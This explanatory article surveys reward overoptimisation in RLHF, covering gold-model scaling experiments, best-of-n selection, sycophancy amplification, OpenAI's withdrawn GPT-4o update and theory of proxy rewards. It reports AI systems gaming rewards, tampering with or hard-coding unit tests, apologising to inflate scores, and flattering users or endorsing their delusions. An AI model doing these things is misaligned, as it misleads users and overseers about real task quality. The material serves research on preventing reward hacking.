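# Overoptimising a learned reward, and proposals to rewrite the reward before the agent uses it

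## How a reward is learned, and where an intermediary would sit

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, so that later actions receive higher rewards. In a board game, the rules determine who wins, and that result supplies the reward. Most of what people want from a language model has no such rules for scoring it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore treats text generation as a decision problem whose reward function is missing and has to come from human data. Developers usually supply it by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. They then train the agent to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.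 This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model's score is an estimate of what people want. An agent that pursues the score hard enough can produce outputs that score well but that people do not want, a failure researchers call overoptimisation. One group of remedies leaves the reward model unchanged and alters its score before the agent receives it. The component that alters the score is an intermediary, and what it can achieve depends on how the score is produced.

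### From comparisons to scores

In some tasks at least, people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train agents. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and marked the clip they preferred. A network learned to predict their choices while the agent trained on the network's predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours, such as a backflip, that had no obvious reward formula.

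In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with such answers. To provide data for the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A network with six billion parameters learned from those pairs, and its scores then guided training on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a reward model that fit their choices perfectly would have reflected considerable disagreement.

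The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split of judgements. A lead of 1 predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, where the gap in points gives the chance of a win. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

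The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 7 from every score for another would leave every predicted probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine r(x, y) only up to a constant C(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt. Developers usually adjust the overall level. OpenAI, for instance, shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. But a single shift doesn't remove the differences between prompts' constants, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for asking people to compare responses to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another, but the standard pipeline does not do this.

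### From scores to a policy

With a score in hand, developers could train the policy simply to maximise it. In practice they also hold it near a reference policy, normally the same model before reward training, and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the trained policy π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate (though only in part), and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

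This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The derivation is short. Divide the objective by β and gather everything under one average; for each prompt the result equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Nothing about π affects Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best available policy is π* itself. In Bayesian terms, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues, the reference policy is the prior and the exponentiated score is the evidence that updates it. The free constant drops out here too. Adding C(x) multiplies every weight for that prompt by the same exp(C(x)/β), and Z(x) absorbs it.

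Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and the model has only three possible replies. Reply A is a vague hint, B is a correct explanation, and C is a long apology that explains little. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × e = 0.82 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01. Dividing each weight by their total, 3.42, gives the middle of the three trained policies below.

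| Policy | A | B | C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.389 | 0.321 | 0.290 | 1.19 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.587 | 2.00 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.935 | 2.86 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an average score of 2.00 and a divergence penalty of 0.77, for a net score of 1.23. The reference policy would net 0.60, and always giving the apology would net 0.70.

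Values of β used in practice are much lower than these. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports experiments at 0.05, and at 0.0325 with larger reward models. With β at 0.05, a one-point lead in the score multiplies the odds of one response over another by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, at the exact optimum. A finite training run may not reach that optimum, but a one-point error in the score still has a very strong effect on which responses the model favours.

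### Proxy reward and true reward

The score is a proxy reward for the true reward, which measures what people actually want from the agent and which usually nobody can observe. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) drew this distinction for rewards written by hand. The designer has a true reward in mind and writes a proxy that produces good behaviour in the situations she has thought of. A learned proxy has two sources of error, because the comparisons only partly capture what people want and the reward model only partly captures the comparisons.

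Suppose the true reward is 1 for the explanation, 0.2 for the apology and 0 for the other reply. The average true reward is 0.32 under the reference policy, 0.38 at β = 2, 0.36 at β = 1 and 0.24 at β = 0.5. As β decreases, it rises and then falls, while the average score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern in trained language models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

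The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once they are used for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it. A proxy may correlate imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball, so that choosing on height alone misses better players. Optimisation may push the proxy into a range where the correlation no longer holds. The correlation may also lack the right causal structure. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Lastly, the agent may manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models of 2022 too weak to do this, but models now exploit graders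 and test harnesses instead of solving the task, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 looks like the strong form. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which by Lambert's account overpowered the primary rewards in training. The resulting model flattered users and even endorsed one who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Offline benchmarks had looked good and trial users had preferred the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it after three days.

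### What an intermediary is

An intermediary is a function F that takes the proxy reward and passes on a rewritten reward,

r̃(x, y) = F(r(x, y), further information),

and the agent trains on r̃ in place of r. In the barest case there is no further information and F has only the score to work with. It may also have access to the output itself, to the policy (for instance, how likely the policy was to produce that output), to several reward models, a set-up that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explores, or to fresh human judgements.

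F's inputs limit what it can do. If it uses only the score and preserves order, it cannot rank the explanation above the apology in the example, because the apology scores higher. It can still change the trained policy, because the gaps between scores determine the weights. Capping every score at 1 lowers the apology's score to match the explanation's. At β = 1, the probabilities become 0.356, 0.483 and 0.161, and the average true reward rises from 0.36 to 0.52, close to the 0.55 that training on the true rewards would give.

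That cap works so well because whoever chose it knew the answer. Its effect also depends on the free constant. A reward model that scored the three replies 10, 11 and 13 would fit the same comparisons equally well, but a cap at 1 would then make all three scores equal and leave the policy at the reference. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to the constant. Multiplying scores by a factor that differs between outputs is sensitive to it too, so any method that does either must first set where zero lies.

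There is precedent for training an agent on something other than the best available estimate of the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recount a 2010 finding by Singh and colleagues that, when an agent has limited abilities, the reward that produces the best behaviour can differ from the measure of success. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a related technique, reward shaping, which adds to a reward to speed up or steer learning without much change to which policy is optimal. An intermediary against overoptimisation, by contrast, generally aims to change the optimal policy, because the policy that is optimal under the proxy is the problem.

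Another remedy is to retrain the reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their agent trained, and found that this prevented it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes adapting the reward model to the policy's changing internal states. Both methods change r itself, whereas an intermediary leaves r fixed, so engineers can compare the original score with the rewritten one. Engineers can also leave the reward unchanged and adjust the optimiser, by stopping early or taking smaller steps. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly from the comparisons, so no separate score passes between components for an intermediary to rewrite.

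The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Rafailov and colleagues note that the standard implementation of RLHF folds the KL penalty into the reward, as r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), and gives the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In that form the usual pipeline already contains an intermediary, which makes it a natural starting point for the six proposals:

- Subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's behaviour becomes less typical of the reference policy, with the KL term as the most common version.
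- Bend the score, as Wang and colleagues do by measuring each response against a reference response to the same prompt and letting gains above that level count for less and less.
- Treat the reward as uncertain: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a hand-written reward as evidence of what its designer meant, and have the agent plan cautiously over the rewards that she might have intended.
- Learn a correction, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do by adding to a hand-written reward a term that they fit to people's preferences over the agent's behaviour.
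- Let a second model discount suspicious rewards: Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, multiply the score by a factor that approaches zero when a trained detector classes the response as an exploit.
- Rewrite the reward so that the agent accepts later corrections, for which Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, scores each action by its predicted value if the agent were to refuse changes to its goal, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

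## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too hard

Overoptimisation is difficult to measure because the true reward is usually unavailable. In principle, researchers could ask people to rate a policy's outputs at many stages of training and see when the ratings start to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI judged this too expensive, because fitting a curve takes many data points, and each point needs many labels to detect the small differences between neighbouring points. They replaced the human raters with a reward model.

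### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human labellers with the six-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT. They froze this model, called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. Each proxy therefore learned from the gold model's preferences, as an ordinary reward model learns from those of human labellers. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the team shifted its scores to give the initial policy an average of zero.

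They then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so they had to measure the divergence during training. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

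Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient.) Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

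The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times that distance. It returns to zero at e times the peak distance.

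With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2. This is a divergence of 4, or about 147 samples.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and the decline is so slow that losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, a divergence of 20.

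Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they then tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

### What moved the peak

With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell smoothly as the model grew. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent in the formula for it. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and the best gold score from 1.79 to 2.24.

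More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

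Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the two methods, although it gives clean trends within each. The methods looked much more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score, where reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

The team also tested the usual safeguard, the KL penalty. A penalised policy settled closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence its gold score was no better than an unpenalised policy's. Stopping training early would have achieved the same result. The penalised policies earned higher proxy scores at the same divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also discourages large steps away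 from the most recent policy, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those it had learned from. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, then each extra proxy point corresponds to half a gold point on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

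That explanation suggests retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal stages and train a fresh reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances are additive, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total gain exceeds that of a single stage by βd log k. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so each further stage adds less than the last. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

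The 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. In its experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. The paper's theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy within divergence K of the reference can then gain at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the early rise in proportion to d. The number of comparisons also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is expected to beat the average by no more than about σ√(2 log 2M).

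The lower ceiling limits the gain, so the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Adding data therefore allows only a little more optimisation. When data is the constraint, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons, M, to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Real responses are not independent draws, but the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

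### The gold model is not a person

All these measurements show how far a proxy departs from another neural network. They leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Labellers can pick an option that only looks right. In one earlier case, a robotic hand trained with human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Two reward models may also share mistakes that a person would not make, which the gold score would miss.

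One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on gold. The best of a hundred was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on gold, as expected from ordinary overoptimisation. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55 on gold, higher than the sponge. Scores on a single question are noisier than averages over many, but anyone who knows the riddle would rank the sponge above the pothole.

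A proxy that agrees more often with the gold model can still train a policy that the gold model rates lower. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to compare pairs of stories and pick the better one. Their gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. Training a four-billion-parameter judge that reasons before giving its verdict raised its agreement with the gold evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with this improved judge rose to a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with the original judge was rated 542.

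Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed test set at every size, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons the policies trained with them reached higher peaks. In the four-billion-parameter case the peak was 961. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive, and Raychev and colleagues say that their gold ratings do not measure human opinion of the stories. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set, because optimisation changes the responses the model has to score.

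### Hacking by selection alone

Best-of-n can overoptimise a learned reward without changing the policy's weights. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. When many bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, the response with the highest proxy score among many tends to be one that the proxy overrates.

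To isolate the effect, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and constructed a proxy that matched the true reward everywhere except among its highest scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Suppose the error affects only the 5% of responses with the highest proxy scores. A random response falls in that group 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of ten does so 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of fifty 92% of the time. An error that barely shows up in an average over ordinary responses can therefore affect nearly every response selected for its proxy score.

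Their second experiment used small proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, with 25% noise added to the labels in some runs. They then used the proxies to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold reward showed the familiar rise and fall. When a proxy was at odds with the gold reward throughout, the best policy was the reference policy, with no selection on the proxy score.

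One proposed remedy is to select less greedily. One version sets n to the value where the true reward peaks. Another keeps n fixed but samples the final response from the n candidates with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score), and tunes λ. With the constructed proxy that was wrong only in its top 5%, the second version raised the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around fifty samples onwards. Both versions need true scores for calibration, which in practice would have to come from a more expensive reward model or another judge.

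The curve need not have a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selecting on a proxy that is off only by a constant does no harm. It also describes a case in which the optimiser changed only a system's prompt. The new prompt led the system to copy the wording of the expected reasons, which raised a measure of how well its stated reasons matched them from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

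### Apologies and agreement

Selection can only return responses that the initial policy already gives. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, and the next update starts from the changed policy, so a small error in the reward can come to dominate the policy's behaviour. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* illustrates this with the reward model that had learned to favour apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, its rewards became inflated, and the training run collapsed.

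The researchers also sorted responses by hand into exploits and normal answers, and compared the activations that each produced in a language model. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploits and 0.75 among normal answers, but only 0.45 between the two groups. The activations therefore differed recognisably between exploits and normal answers, at least once people had identified the exploits.

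Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, is harder to spot because people often like it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reward training makes it more frequent. Their result applies to any behaviour. Let g be 1 for responses that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and let w = exp(r/β) be the weight that the optimal policy places on a response with score r, where β is now the coefficient of the KL penalty. The behaviour's frequency under the optimal policy is the reference average of g·w divided by the reference average of w. Subtracting its original frequency leaves

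change in frequency = Cov(g, w) / E[w],

with both quantities taken over the reference policy's responses. The behaviour spreads exactly when the responses that show it carry above-average weight. In the earlier example of the crashing program, at β = 1, the average weight is 3.42 and the covariance between apologising and weight is 1.67. Their ratio is 0.49, which is the rise in the apology's probability from 0.10 to 0.59.

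Gentle optimisation favours whichever type of response scores higher on average, agreeing or correcting, but under strong optimisation a few extreme scores can reverse the outcome. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user's error and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0, and the rest, which are warm and beautifully written, score 4. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.4. With gentler optimisation, at β = 4, training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 48%, so a developer who tried this first would have seen sycophancy go down. With stronger optimisation, at β = 1, training raises the share from 50% to 70%.

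Shapira and colleagues trace the reward's tilt towards agreement to comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. If labellers favour agreement in these pairs, measured by the average log-odds of their choices, a reward model that fits the choices perfectly will favour it too. Labellers may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. More comparisons from the same people would not remove the tilt, because this part of the analysis already assumes unlimited data. The tilt comes from the gap between labels and intentions, which the gold-model experiments could not measure.

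To measure how often reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then ran best-of-n with a separate model. Sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on the others, which shows that optimisation amplifies whichever kind of response the reward favours, sycophantic or not.

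The proposed remedy is an intermediary that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The amount is just enough to keep such responses as common as they were before training, which is 0.85 in the invented example at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction yields the policy closest to the ordinary trained policy among all those that avoid an increase in sycophancy, but they did not test it in training. The correction also depends on a detector of agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

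### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was a failure of this kind, in a product that OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished the next day, and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

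The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Lambert singles out the thumbs ratings, but OpenAI believes that all the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably added to the shift, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

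OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The case supports the conclusion that one reward signal had been limiting the effect of a flaw in another, and that changing the balance between them let that flaw have more effect. It does not support the broader claim that thumbs-up data made the model sycophantic.

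The account also explains why the tests missed the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable user trial. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so part of the evidence for releasing the model came from the same sort of feedback that had helped to train it. An evaluation with the same bias as the reward will give high scores to the behaviour that bias produces.

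### Learned rewards and automatic tests

Reward hacking also occurs when the reward isn't learned from judgements. In programming tasks, the reward often comes from unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the results. If the task is to sort any list and the tests try three particular lists, a program can pass by storing the three sorted lists or by tampering with the tests. The score still follows the specification, so the specification is at fault. Shapira and colleagues likewise say that when a reward that directly checks correctness favours bad outputs, the check is written wrongly, whereas a bias in a learned reward reflects the judgements it was learned from.

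The repairs therefore differ. Developers can add hidden inputs to a test or stop the agent from editing it without collecting more human preferences. Some intermediaries also stop being useful. A pass-or-fail reward has two values, so bending the scale only changes the size of the gap between them. Running several copies of the same flawed test gives no warning, because they all give the same result. An intermediary that examines the submitted program could still detect the stored answers.

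A single training run can contain both kinds of reward. OpenAI describes combining signals about whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. When such a model gets worse as its total reward rises, developers have to find out which signal is responsible before they can choose a fix.

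## When an imperfect reward does harm and when it does not

The gold-model experiments show that the true reward can fall while the proxy rises, but not whether it must. Sometimes training on a flawed reward only improves the true reward. To find out what distinguishes the two cases, theorists have built simplified models in which they can compute the true reward and compare it with the proxy at every stage.

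### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about, and considers a proxy reward that includes only some of them. For a recommendation system, the attributes might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward rises with every attribute, while the proxy depends only on those it includes and rises with each of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, such as users' attention and screen space, and each has a lowest possible value.

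Under these assumptions, if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The agent could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so it had not yet reached its maximum.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a version with two goods that is easy to compute. The goods are revenue, x, and well-being, y. The true reward is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and the feasible states are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a good uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. The best state has x = y = 3.32 and a true reward of 6.64. In this example, the proxy measures only revenue and the system starts at x = y = 3. The table shows one route to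 the proxy's maximum.

| Stage | Revenue (proxy reward) | Well-being | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources spent on revenue | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Well-being cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Well-being cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Well-being cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The true reward rises while there are spare resources and falls once revenue can grow only by reducing well-being. Giving up the last unit of well-being adds only 0.08 to revenue. But if the system started at x = y = 2, it would end at the same point and its true reward would rise slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

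Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or bad, and at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. If well-being could fall to −5 in the example, the true reward would end at −0.68.

Neth objects that the theorem does not show that real attributes can fall that far, and in the example the floor at zero protects the system that starts at x = y = 2. Neth's second objection is that the theorem's condition excludes any true reward that has a worst possible value. For instance, passing x + y through a sigmoid squeezes it between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Optimising revenue would do the same kind of damage as before, but the condition would no longer hold.

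Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they were at the start. In the example, the condition holds at x = y = 3 and fails at x = y = 2. It depends only on how states rank, so it does not require a precise numerical scale of value. But it assumes much of what is in dispute, because anyone who accepts it has already agreed that no feasible amount of revenue makes up for the lowest level of well-being. Like the original theorem, the result applies to the end of optimisation and does not show how soon the harm begins.

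A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best state, by 2.40 in the example, but may still improve on the starting state. Neth uses this shortfall to decide when a proxy is worth using. If finding and maximising the true reward would lose more than 2.40 in value, the proxy is the better choice.

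A proxy also stays beneficial in the model if the agent has to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the true reward, and the system in the table stops at 6.58. But the agent would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has measured. Designers can instead keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the system reaches the best state if the proxy always covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most and the least true reward, while the agent holds the rest fixed. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on the true reward, and that people use proxies because they cannot do so.

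Neth's own suggestion is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, then build a better proxy and start again. OpenAI did something like this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. The method requires knowing only whether the true reward is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell if the effects appear late or have other causes.

Including every attribute does not remove the problem, because the proxy can still weight them wrongly. In the two-good example, a proxy of 19x + y has its maximum at x = 4.25 and y = 0, the same state that a proxy for revenue alone would produce. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that a proxy of this kind can lead to any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, but to nothing worse than the worst of these states. In the example, the worst of them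 is worth 4.25, while the worst feasible state, with both goods at zero, is worth 0. Including every attribute therefore limits the damage, by an amount that depends on which trade-offs are possible.

### Rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy as far as it can in that direction.

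Suppose a model receives two requests equally often, one for code and one for an opinion of the user's poem. Let p be the probability that it writes working code and q the probability that it flatters the user. Each policy is then a point (p, q) in a square. If the proxy reward is p + 0.5q and the true reward is p − 0.5q, both favour working code, but the proxy also rewards flattery, which the true reward penalises. The directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 53° apart.

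Training starts in the middle of the square, at p = q = 0.5, and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It raises p twice as fast as q until p reaches 1 and q reaches 0.75. By then the proxy has gained 0.625 and the true reward 0.375. Since p can rise no further, training can now increase the proxy only through more flattery. As q goes from 0.75 to 1, the proxy gains another 0.125 and the true reward loses 0.125. The reward function stayed the same throughout, and the harm began when training reached the edge of the square and changed direction.

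The same thing happens in larger problems. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart and training starts inside the polytope, training raises both at first. The path turns each time it meets a new face, and any turn may point it more than 90° away from the true reward. The proxy also gains less per unit of distance after each turn, which is a warning sign.

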